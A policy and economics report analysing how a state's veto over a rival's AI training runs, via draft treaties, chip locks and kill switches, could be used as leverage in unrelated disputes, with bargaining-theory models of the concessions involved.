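# Hold-up risk when a rival's veto over AI training becomes leverage in unrelated disputes

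## What a veto over a rival's AI training is and how it becomes leverage

A compute veto is a state's power to stop another state's AI training run by withholding approval. No state holds one today. Some writers on AI policy want rival powers such as the United States and China to hold one over each other, so that neither can build more capable AI than the other will accept. One risk is that a state with a veto could offer its approval in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

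Suppose the two governments had signed such an agreement. An American company spends two years and many billions of dollars on a data centre, installs the chips, and files the plan for its next model with the Chinese authority that must approve it. The plan meets every safety condition in the agreement, but weeks pass without an answer. Then, at a meeting about something else, a Chinese diplomat remarks that approval would come more easily if Washington cancelled an arms sale to Taiwan. Beijing has not called the run dangerous or formally refused it. The chips sit idle while the American government weighs the run against the arms sale.

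The veto discussed here applies to a frontier training run, the computation that produces an AI model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. Such a run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months. Compute, meaning those chips and the computing time developers use to train and run models, is the obvious place to attach a veto. Chips are physical objects that governments can count, unlike ideas, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. A keyholder is a state or body that must give its approval, often as a cryptographic signature, before chips may run or a training run may start. Existing designs range from draft treaties to chips that stop working without a fresh licence.

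The usual argument for giving a rival a veto over AI training is mutual restraint. Each government may believe that training ever more capable systems at full speed is dangerous and still do it, because it expects the other to. A promise to slow down does not help much, since neither can be sure of catching a breach in time. If neither can start a large training run without the other's signature, neither has to race because it suspects the other is racing.

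Another argument for giving a rival a veto is that it could help prevent a power grab at home. A government with sole control of the most capable AI might use it to escape the checks imposed by elections, courts and soldiers willing to disobey. Those checks depend on people the government can appoint, dismiss or frighten. A foreign veto holder is out of its reach, and a hostile one has strong reason to refuse. A rival is a good guard against a power grab because it does not share the government's aims, but for the same reason there are many things it would want in return for its approval.

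### Hold-up and issue linkage

The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) analyzed the underlying problem for private contracts in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In their example, a printer installs a press to serve one publisher for $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to operate and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day. The next-best customer would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer to a little over $3,500 and the printer will accept, because every alternative is worse. The publisher then captures almost $2,000 a day that the printer was counting on when it bought the press.

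That is hold-up, in which one party extracts a concession from another that has already invested and now depends on its consent. A printer who expects this may never buy the press. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), called the change in the parties' positions the "fundamental transformation". Before the investment, each party has many possible partners and can walk away, but afterwards the two are stuck with each other. Williamson added that no contract can cover every contingency, which leaves gaps that a party can exploit.

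Klein, Crawford and Alchian thought that firms facing this danger would often merge. Their main historical case was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors and, they argued, exploited it until General Motors bought the company outright in 1926. Ronald Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, disputed that any hold-up had taken place. The dispute is a warning for anyone applying this theory to diplomatic history, since a hold-up is much easier to model than to document. Unlike firms, rival states cannot merge, so they have to rely on the contract alone.

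With a compute veto, the data centre is in the position of the press, and the state holding the veto is in the position of the publisher. The hold-up problem is worse here because the state may lose nothing by blocking its rival's training run, and may even prefer that the run never happen. It can then hold out longer than the publisher, whose threat to walk away is partly a bluff because it needs its pages printed.

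How long the keyholder can wait depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if no one decides. If a run cannot start without a signature, the default is no run, and the keyholder can block it by leaving the request unanswered. The developer's position depends on its outside option, which is what it can still get without a deal. It might train a smaller model that needs no approval or use chips that the agreement does not cover, or its government might withdraw from the agreement. The better these alternatives are, the less the keyholder can extract. But good alternatives also mean that the veto restrains very little, which causes most of the difficulty in designing one.

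Issue linkage is the broader practice of making agreement on one matter conditional on concessions in another. Diplomats do it constantly, often to everyone's benefit. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett's *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979) explains how two governments can strike a bargain across two issues when neither issue alone offers gains to both. Linkage turns into hold-up when one side has already invested, counting on the other's consent. A government that declines an ordinary trade keeps what it had, but in the data centre story, declining means losing the use of something already built.

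### Three uses of a veto

The veto exists so that a keyholder can refuse a dangerous run, such as one where the developer cannot show that it will keep control of the model. A keyholder who refuses for this reason would not accept payment to change its answer, and would lift the refusal once the danger was gone.

The state holding the veto might also bargain over AI itself. It could agree to approve the run only if the other state slows its next one, accepts more testing or shares access to the finished model. The developer may resent this leverage, but it concerns the issue the two states wrote the agreement to settle. Many supporters of mutual vetoes would welcome this kind of bargaining.

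The rival might also use its veto to bargain over an unrelated issue, such as Taiwan, tariffs or sanctions. In this report, "hold-up risk" refers only to this use of the veto.

In principle, outsiders can tell a safety refusal from a demand for a concession by seeing what changes the keyholder's mind. If the keyholder approves the training once the developer fixes the safety problem, the objection was real. If it still withholds approval until Washington cancels an arms sale, the objection was a pretext, a permitted ground for refusal given in place of the real one. In practice, outsiders rarely see such a clear case, because the keyholder may give no reason or several reasons may be true at once.

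Chip export controls show that the line can be unclear even when everyone is candid. The United States limits which AI chips Chinese buyers may have. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. That week, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict access further, including at overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

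Suppose that China withheld approval for an American run until Washington lifted those limits. A Chinese negotiator could fairly call this bargaining over AI, because an agreement about the pace of training means little if one side also controls the other's supply of hardware. An American negotiator could fairly reply that Beijing was using an AI agreement to overturn a trade and security policy. Bessent also mixed AI with security when he defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

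The most workable way to separate bargaining over AI from leverage in unrelated disputes is by what the concession would do. Loosening limits on data-centre chips counts as bargaining over AI because it changes what China can train, whereas cutting a tariff on holiday decorations does not. Trade negotiators tend to produce packages that contain both kinds of concession, and no definition will put such a package entirely in one category.

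The arms sale in the opening example is also realistic. China already presses the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan, most prominently at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). After the summit, the United States paused a $14 billion package. The official reason is that American forces need the munitions for the war with Iran. But Trump has called the sales a "very good negotiating chip", as Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk recount in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026). They write that China takes the pause as proof that it has a say in the timing of such sales, if not a veto.

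"Holdup" in the title just means delay, and the American president is withholding an American approval, so this is not an example of a rival using a veto. The case does show that Washington and Beijing already bargain over arms for Taiwan. It also shows that a withheld approval can have a respectable official reason and a bargaining use at the same time, and that outsiders can't tell how much each one counts.

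### Where US-China AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

The two governments have a forum for talks, a planned channel for emergencies and an understanding about weapons. Nothing they agreed in 2026 gives either government a say over the other's training runs.

In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming meeting as the first AI dialogue between the US and China under the Trump administration. The talks took place within a round of economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater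 Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They match closely, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

The channel is for warnings after something has gone wrong. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, ruled out anything more ambitious, writing in a post that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

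Trump was blunter, telling reporters on 26 September, the day the announcement became public, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. A president who objects to governing AI jointly is unlikely to let Beijing approve American training runs. Washington has taken little such power even for itself. The government review in an executive order that Trump signed in June is voluntary and comes after training. Developers of the most advanced models may submit them up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, KSL also reported.

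In November the two leaders met again, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. This limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict training. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

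The dialogue promised for November had no public date as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release, which would bring the talks closer to the subject of permission than they had come so far. A week later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued for much the same agenda in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026). He reasoned that an incident channel helps only after a problem has occurred, so the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Neither suggestion would have one state approve the other's models.

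For hold-up, the other issues negotiated alongside AI matter more than the thin content of the AI agreements. Bessent handles both AI and trade. The September summit that produced the incident channel also extended a tariff truce by two months, and the White House used it to press for more Chinese rare earths, metals whose export China had restricted in response to American tariffs, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in May that Beijing wanted to avoid new tariffs and export controls and to see Washington put pressure on Taiwan (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). If China held a veto over AI training, it would already have these demands to make, and the United States would have its own if it held one, with rare earths near the top.

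There is some evidence that the two governments can keep AI separate when they choose. The understanding on military AI went ahead even though new chip restrictions had come only three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But an understanding with no known mechanism places little burden on either side, so neither had much to gain by holding it back. Withholding a signature would bring much more leverage if a finished data centre had to sit idle until it was given. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne reported that the fate of the tariff truce also seems likely to be settled there.

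## Three AI proposals that give a rival power to refuse

Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI training depend on outside approval. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Four would have an authority approve training runs in advance, four include kill switches, and three include licences that a chip needs in order to run.

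A plan's hold-up risk depends on who may refuse, what a refusal stops, what happens if nobody acts and how long an approval lasts. Three proposals differ on all four points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) of a study for the British research agency ARIA describes chips that follow only rules that several governments have signed. In the essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests a weekly signature for all the world's large AI hardware.

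| Proposal | Who may refuse | What a refusal stops | If nobody acts | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The American or the Chinese inspector | One medium-sized training run | The run does not start | For that run, unless a technical body pauses it |
| Aarne and Petrie | Any approving state | New rules and, once the old ones expire, every chip in the scheme | The chips lock down | A set period, such as three months |
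| Buterin | Any of three international bodies | All industrial AI hardware in the scheme | The hardware stops within a week | One week |

### MIRI's treaty: one inspector from each side

The MIRI draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. A developer who plans to use more than 10^22 FLOP must first report the run, including all its code and data, to an international technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing.

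Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. Article IV requires them to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but it does not limit refusals to that ground or set a deadline for answering. An inspector with instructions from Beijing could therefore block an American run indefinitely without giving a reason. The veto is reciprocal, so Washington could respond by withholding approval of Chinese runs.

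The missing deadline is odd, because the draft by Scher and colleagues sets short ones elsewhere. A government that receives a complaint under Article XI has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Article XII lets states use sabotage or military force as a last resort against a forbidden AI project, but bars them from using this as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources. Article IV has no similar rule to stop a state from withholding its inspectors' sign-off for ulterior motives.

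A government still waiting for approval could file a complaint under Article XI. If talks failed, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, which governs the treaty and initially has two members, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so the government withholding approval would have to agree to a ruling against itself. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the treaty from May 2026, suggests that the Council could serve as a neutral arbitrator, which is plausible for a dispute between two other countries but not for one between the Council's own members.

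The consensus rule also applies to the treaty's limits. Each government can veto the technical body's decisions, and if the two disagree about a proposed change, the existing rule stands. The exception is that the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, on unmonitored groups of chips and on research if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

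This exception allows a different kind of hold-up. If the technical body lowered the training limit after discovering that small models had become dangerous, China could refuse to extend the new limit unless Washington cut its tariffs. China would then be blocking a safety measure rather than a training run, and the government more worried about AI would be the one under pressure to make concessions. The Council also needs consensus to adopt its budget and appoint the head of the technical body, so either member could withhold its consent to those decisions.

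### Why the ban on large runs lowers the stakes

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. The inspectors' approval therefore matters only for runs below those limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, the largest run an inspector could block would occupy 1,600 of these chips for about a week. Those chips would cost about $50 million, far less than the billions at stake in a frontier data centre.

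The ban would cover models that were already ordinary when MIRI published the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. Blocking a smaller run would annoy a developer but give a rival little leverage to stop an arms sale. Nobody would build a new data centre for a prohibited run, so a rival would have no such investment to exploit.

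The draft does leave some larger targets for hold-up. The technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exception may permit a training run above the ban's size limit, or create a presumption that the technical body will approve a medium-sized one. Either Council member can veto an exception. Article IV is also unclear on whether runs with this presumption would still need the two inspectors' signatures.

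More money may be at stake under Article V, which requires the technical body to approve every planned transfer of AI chips, even within a country. Each Council member can veto the body's decisions, so either could apparently block a shipment of chips meant only for running existing models. The treaty permits running existing models, and this would probably be the AI industry's main business once frontier training had stopped.

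Countries outside the Council would be the most exposed. A French developer would need both an American and a Chinese signature for a medium-sized training run, but France would have no signature to withhold in return.

Frontier training could also become a bargaining issue again. MIRI wants the ban to last until researchers know how to build superhuman AI safely, which could take decades. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect only when the whole Council agrees. If the United States concluded that the ban could safely end and China disagreed, China could demand major concessions in return for its consent. Strictly, this would be ordinary issue linkage, since the United States would be asking for a new freedom. It would be closer to hold-up if American companies had maintained large data centres because they expected the ban to end.

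Leaving the treaty would be difficult. Under Article XV, a country must give twelve months' notice and declare that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. During those months, it must send its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Other countries may still act against it after it leaves if it pursues superhuman AI. MIRI's shorter account mentions only steps to ensure that the country does not keep the capacity to build such a system, which makes leaving sound easier than it is under the article.

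These terms serve the treaty's purpose, because a country that could leave with its data centres intact could start racing the next day. But they also make leaving a very poor alternative for a government facing an unreasonable demand. A great power might ignore the exit rules, as Scher and colleagues partly concede when they note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

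In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make leaving the treaty even harder. American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's large groups of chips. Governments could also require new chips to carry locks that open only with continuing approval from several countries. They left both ideas out of the treaty itself. Either would extend the veto from medium-sized training runs to the hardware behind a country's whole AI industry.

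### Chips that stop when governments disagree

The ARIA study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), centres on a version of those locks. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, check what the chip is doing and block anything that broke the rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

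Governments could use the system only to prove facts to each other, such as how much compute they used to train a model. They could also use it to enforce rules, such as requiring several states to approve a large new training run.

In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, those rules would be controlled by a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, each holding a cryptographic key. A new set of rules would take effect only if all of them signed it. Each set would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip would lock down if its owner had not installed a newer set by then.

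Rules expire for a good safety reason, since a developer could otherwise avoid a stricter rule by never installing the update. But expiry also lets an approver eventually stop every chip in the scheme by refusing to sign a new set of rules. If rules lasted forever, the same refusal would only keep the old set in force.

A state that refused would also stop its own chips, so it would lose more than it would by having a MIRI inspector block a single foreign run. But a country whose economy depended heavily on AI would suffer more from a lockdown than one with few AI chips, and could not wait as long.

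Aarne and Petrie warn that a deadlock could shut down every device and let approvers "extract excessive concessions from others". They worry most about a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign and keep its own data centres running while everyone else's stopped. They discuss hold-up more directly than the other two proposals do, but they do not distinguish demands about AI from other demands.

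Their main remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules when the whole group cannot agree on new ones. In the simplest version, one signature would be enough. That would prevent a shutdown, but it would also make cheating easier. A government could publicly sign a stricter set of rules, secretly extend the old set and keep using it in some of its data centres.

Requiring more signatures makes such cheating harder but brings back some of the hold-up risk. If three approvers needed a majority to extend the rules, any two could refuse together and make demands of the third. With only the United States and China as approvers, the choice is between requiring one signature and requiring both. If one is enough, each side must trust the other not to extend the old rules in secret. If both are necessary, each has a full veto again.

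The other remedy is a restrictive baseline ruleset that chips would fall back on when the current rules expired. It would always allow small computations. A more ambitious baseline might allow almost everything except AI research and development, so that hospitals and banks could keep using existing models while governments argued. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. They expect it to be very hard to build into early versions and doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

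Aarne and Petrie also considered replacing unanimity with a vote. If new rules need *k* of *n* votes, only a state with more than *n − k* votes can block them alone. A state without that many would have to fear that the others would vote together against it, for instance to slow a type of chip that it mainly uses. They therefore expect major powers to insist on enough votes for a veto.

None of this hardware is close to use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty control methods and put the joint signing of training runs in the least developed category, with no prototype. His open questions include what the system should do by default when a signatory does not respond. Ansari also expects many states to reject any system that centralizes the power to disable chips remotely, because it would create a "single point of geopolitical leverage".

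### The argument that weaker states should have leverage

Aarne and Petrie treat the veto as a flaw to repair, but they also consider "embracing" it, on the grounds that AI development could affect everyone's survival and should perhaps need the consent of every major state.

Their more practical argument is that a veto would give countries falling behind in AI a peaceful way to protect their position. A leading country could use its AI systems to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up. It might then develop weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack while it was still strong militarily.

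The simplest version of the veto would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' compute. A narrower one would cover only new kinds of frontier training and large expansions in the use of existing models. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such a veto regularly. It is meant to give lagging states the leverage to make leaders slow down or share their technology. They compare it to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, though withholding a signature would serve the same purpose with less risk of war.

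This argument suggests that it would be hard to design a veto without hold-up. If the leader will slow down only because its rival can hurt it, removing the rival's power to hurt it would also remove the reason to slow down. The concessions Aarne and Petrie have in mind do concern AI: slower development, access to technology, a fairer division of the benefits and higher safety standards. But the chip checks only whether the signature is valid, so a government could get that signature either by slowing its research or by abandoning an ally.

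They do suggest limiting the whole system to genuine threats to international security, and say states could write protections against abuse into their laws or constitutions. This would make it harder to demand lower tariffs on furniture. It would do much less to prevent demands over Taiwan, since Beijing regards American arms sales there as a threat to its security and could say so openly.

Hold-up could also weaken the agreement that the veto is meant to enforce. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rivals would keep to an AI agreement. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 for each side. A state that breaks away first can expect

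*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w*,

where *U* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance of winning after breaking away first. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. The agreement is stable as long as the result is less than 1.

They take 1.5 as a reasonable value for *U* and 10 percent for *p*. If *w* is 60 percent, breaking away is worth 0.81, so both states should stay. But in the model, staying always brings the full value of 1. If one state had to make concessions to get its approvals, and these reduced that value by a fifth, staying would be worth 0.8, slightly less than breaking away. The exact numbers mean little, but a rival that demands too much can push the other side back into the race.

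Aarne and Petrie themselves lean towards a milder system in which chips only provide evidence of compliance. They think it would probably be more stable, if the evidence was enough to control the dangers, because a state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once without first having to unlock its own chips. No government could shut down another's chips by refusing to sign, but any government could stop complying at any moment, and the others would have to respond with sanctions or by resuming the race.

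### Buterin's weekly signature

Buterin wanted to be able to slow AI down in an emergency by cutting the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. This would give people time to prepare for more dangerous systems. He presented it as an option if legal liability for AI damage proved too weak.

His plan would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless the chip received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

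The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not approve American data centres and refuse Chinese ones, or spare the armed forces while stopping everyone else. Buterin chose this design because he distrusted rules that exempt the military and thought any limits should apply to everyone equally. The design also makes hold-up harder, because a body that refused to sign in order to punish the United States would also shut down data centres in China, Europe and India, whose governments would have strong reason to object.

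The design still leaves some leverage. Three bodies signing every week would have to produce 156 signatures a year, and missing one would stop the hardware. A country with little AI might not mind a worldwide shutdown, or might bet that richer countries would pay to end it.

Buterin also did not name the three bodies or explain how they would make decisions. If one of them required unanimous consent, any member could block its signature, which would restore the veto he had taken away from individual states. A majority vote would avoid this, but a state's data centres could then be switched off by a decision it had opposed.

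He argued that the mere ability to pause AI would do little harm to developers until a critical moment. That holds only if nobody threatens a pause. A company deciding whether to build a data centre would have to consider the chance of a shutdown over the centre's whole life, even if every signature had so far arrived on time.

### Kill switches for allies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, would give America's allies the power to refuse. The United States would build advanced AI together with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

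The switches are there in case Washington tries to seize the project for itself once it succeeds. A German chancellor could hardly stop American soldiers from entering a data centre in Texas, but might be able to make the chips inside useless. The note does not specify whether one country could use the switches alone or several would have to agree. If one were enough, each ally would have a powerful threat in any serious dispute with Washington, including one about trade.

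MacAskill is comfortable with some leverage of this kind. He suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could pressure the United States to join the project by threatening to withhold the equipment it needs. That threat would support an agreement about AI, but the same countries could make it for other reasons.

Power over training runs would lie mostly with the United States. Member countries would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10^27 FLOP. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the note does not list such approvals among the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The United States could apparently refuse a Japanese or German run without any other member's support.

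China would be welcome to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes that Washington would not accept that, so China would have no access to the kill switches. He also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders, despite its central role in making AI chips, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could apply later as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing would have gained a concession on Taiwan's status just because it might join, even though it would hold no veto over AI training.

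## How much a withheld approval can extract

How much a state can extract by withholding approval depends on what each side would lose without a deal. Bargaining theory offers a simple way to quantify this. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational parties who would both gain from a deal, but disagree about its terms, would choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains. A party's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. If one side can compensate the other at full value, both gain the same amount.

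Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, argues that there is reason to expect an even split because whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks collapse, and so has less reason to be tough. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that ordinary haggling can produce the same split. In its models, two parties take turns making offers, and either impatience or the risk of a breakdown pushes them to agree. As that pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

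### A run worth 100

Suppose state A wants to start a training run worth 100 to it. The run would leave its rival B worse off by 20, perhaps because A's companies and armed forces would pull further ahead. B alone can block the run. These numbers are illustrative, and the units could be billions of dollars or any other measure of gains and losses that both governments can use.

If B blocks the run, both sides get 0. If the run goes ahead, A gets 100 and B loses 20, so together they are 80 better off. An equal split of that gain gives each side 40. To reach it, A must make a concession worth 60, which leaves A with 100 − 60 = 40 and B with −20 + 60 = 40. The first 20 compensates B for the harm, and the other 40 is B's share of the gain.

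Most of the concession is not compensation for harm. Even if the run did not hurt B at all, B could still extract 50, half of what the run is worth to A. If B expected to lose 120, the run would hurt B more than it helped A, so no concession worth making for A would change B's mind. B would then be using the veto for its intended purpose.

A cannot observe how much harm B expects, which gives B a reason to exaggerate. If B convinces A that it would lose 60 from the run, splitting the apparent gain equally requires A to concede 80. B's true loss is still 20, so its net gain is 60 instead of 40. A government that knows this will tend to discount its rival's warnings, even honest ones.

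The same calculation works for any set of numbers. Let *a* and *b* be what A and B get if the run goes ahead without a concession, and let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be what they get if they fail to agree. The concession is then

½ × [(*a* − *a*₀) − (*b* − *b*₀)],

or half the difference between what A gains from approval and what B gains. In the example, that is ½ × [100 − (−20)] = 60.

### When A has to build first

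The example has left out the cost of the data centre. Suppose A must spend 50 on it before it can ask for approval, and the building has no other use. That money is gone whether or not B approves, so it does not affect the bargaining. A still gains 100 from approval and concedes 60, so it loses 10 over the whole project (100 − 50 − 60 = −10).

If A expects this, it does not build, and both states lose their share of a joint gain of 100 − 50 − 20 = 30. If they had agreed on terms before construction, each would have gained 15, with A conceding 35 and keeping 100 − 50 − 35 = 15.

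An early settlement may not last, since B can reopen the terms once the building is up. Companies can protect themselves against this in several ways, including formal contracts and long relationships that neither side wants to spoil. Shotts (2015), writing about the risks governments pose to multinational companies, argues that many of these remedies are hard to apply to sovereign states because states have too much power and many political leaders think only in the short term.

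The model also treats A as a single party, when a company would probably pay for the data centre and the government would make the concession. The government might value the run at only 30 even if the company valued it at 100. B could then extract ½ × (30 + 20) = 25, and it could not get a large foreign-policy concession by threatening a project the government cared little about. The company would still have a strong reason to lobby for a deal, because the government would be the one making the concession.

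### Changing one condition at a time

The table returns to the example without the cost of construction and changes one condition in each row.

| Condition | If there is no deal (A, B) | If runs go ahead with no concession (A, B) | Gain to each after a deal | Concession by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B can block | 0, 0 | 100, −20 | 40 | 60 |
| Each can block the other's equal run | 0, 0 | 80, 80 | 80 | 0 |
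| Each can block, but B's run is worth 40 and costs A 8 | 0, 0 | 92, 20 | 56 | 36 |
| A can leave and still get 50, while B still suffers 20 | 50, −20 | 100, −20 | 25 | 25 |
| Silence means approval, after a delay costing A 8 | 92, −20 | 100, −20 | 4 | 4 |

In an example where two states hold equal vetoes over each other's training runs, each gains 100 from its own run and loses 20 from the other's. Each nets 80 if both runs go ahead and nothing if they block each other, so neither has to pay for the other's approval. Each can still block a run that it truly fears.

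That result holds only if the two states need each other's approval about equally. If B's run is worth only 40 to B and leaves A worse off by only 8, A gets 100 − 8 = 92 when both runs go ahead, while B gets 40 − 20 = 20. Splitting the combined gain of 112 equally gives each state 56, so A has to concede 92 − 56 = 36. A reciprocal veto therefore gives limited protection to a state that is far ahead in AI, because that state has more to lose if both runs are blocked.

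Timing also matters. If A has a finished data centre waiting and B will not need A's approval for another year, A cannot retaliate immediately, so the bargaining looks more like the first row of the table. France would always be in that row because MIRI's draft treaty gives it no veto.

A good alternative also helps A. Suppose A can leave the agreement and train a smaller or later model that is worth 50 to A and still leaves B worse off by 20. A deal now adds only 50 to what the two states would get without one, so each gains 25. A concedes 25 and keeps 75.

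This assumes that A could use its alternative while the dispute continued. If A could get the 50 only by leaving for good, its threat would be weaker. In models where the parties take turns making offers, such an exit only sets the minimum that B must leave to A. B would have to leave A with 50 and could extract the other 50, not much less than the original 60. MIRI's strict exit terms could make the alternative worth far less than 50.

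Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) models a superpower that can use force without the Security Council's permission. Another permanent member might prefer that nobody act, but accept a compromise because its veto would not stop the superpower. A country that could plausibly train AI without its rival's approval would have a similar advantage.

In the final row, the run goes ahead if B does not answer. Without a deal, A loses only 8, because of the delay. Settling at once avoids that loss, and the two states split the 8 equally, so A concedes 4. The concession stays this low only if B cannot openly refuse. If B can, the no-deal payoffs return to zero and the concession to 60, however short the deadline.

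In the last two rows, A concedes less but restraint is lost, because the run or a substitute for it happens anyway and B still suffers the 20.

### Who can afford to wait

B can extract more because it would rather the run never happened, whereas the publisher needs its pages printed. If B instead gained 20 from the run, as an ordinary customer might, it could extract only ½ × (100 − 20) = 40.

But B wants the concession, and waiting can shrink it. A frontier model earns the most while it is ahead of its competitors. Suppose each week of delay takes 5 off the value of A's run. After four weeks the run is worth 80, the joint gain has fallen from 80 to 60, and each side's share from 40 to 30. If B's developers can use those four weeks to catch up, and this is worth 10 to B, then B is no worse off for waiting, while A has lost 10. Faster progress in AI increases A's loss from each week of delay,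 and may also let B close more of the gap.

An equal split also assumes that both sides are equally willing to wait. If A discounts the future three times as fast as B, the standard model of alternating offers gives B three-quarters of the joint gain when offers follow each other quickly. B would get 60 of the joint gain of 80. A would have to make a concession of 80 to give B that much, and would keep 20.

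Wagner (1988) points out in *Economic Interdependence, Bargaining Power, and Political Influence* that the side with less need of a deal may still be the more impatient one. If B's leader wanted a tariff settlement before a summit, B might be unable to hold up A's training run for long, even though B gained nothing from the run itself.

In the model, A and B settle immediately, so no data centre ever sits idle. Real negotiators take longer, often because neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal. But *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that when bargainers' payoffs depend on how they treat each other until they settle, costly delays are possible even if both sides are rational and fully informed, provided they are patient enough. Two governments that could answer a withheld signature with tariffs or export restrictions would be bargaining in roughly these conditions.

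### When linking issues helps both sides

The 60 in the example could represent any kind of concession. B might ask A to slow its next training run or to cancel an arms sale to Taiwan. B's choice depends on how much A would lose from each and how much B would gain.

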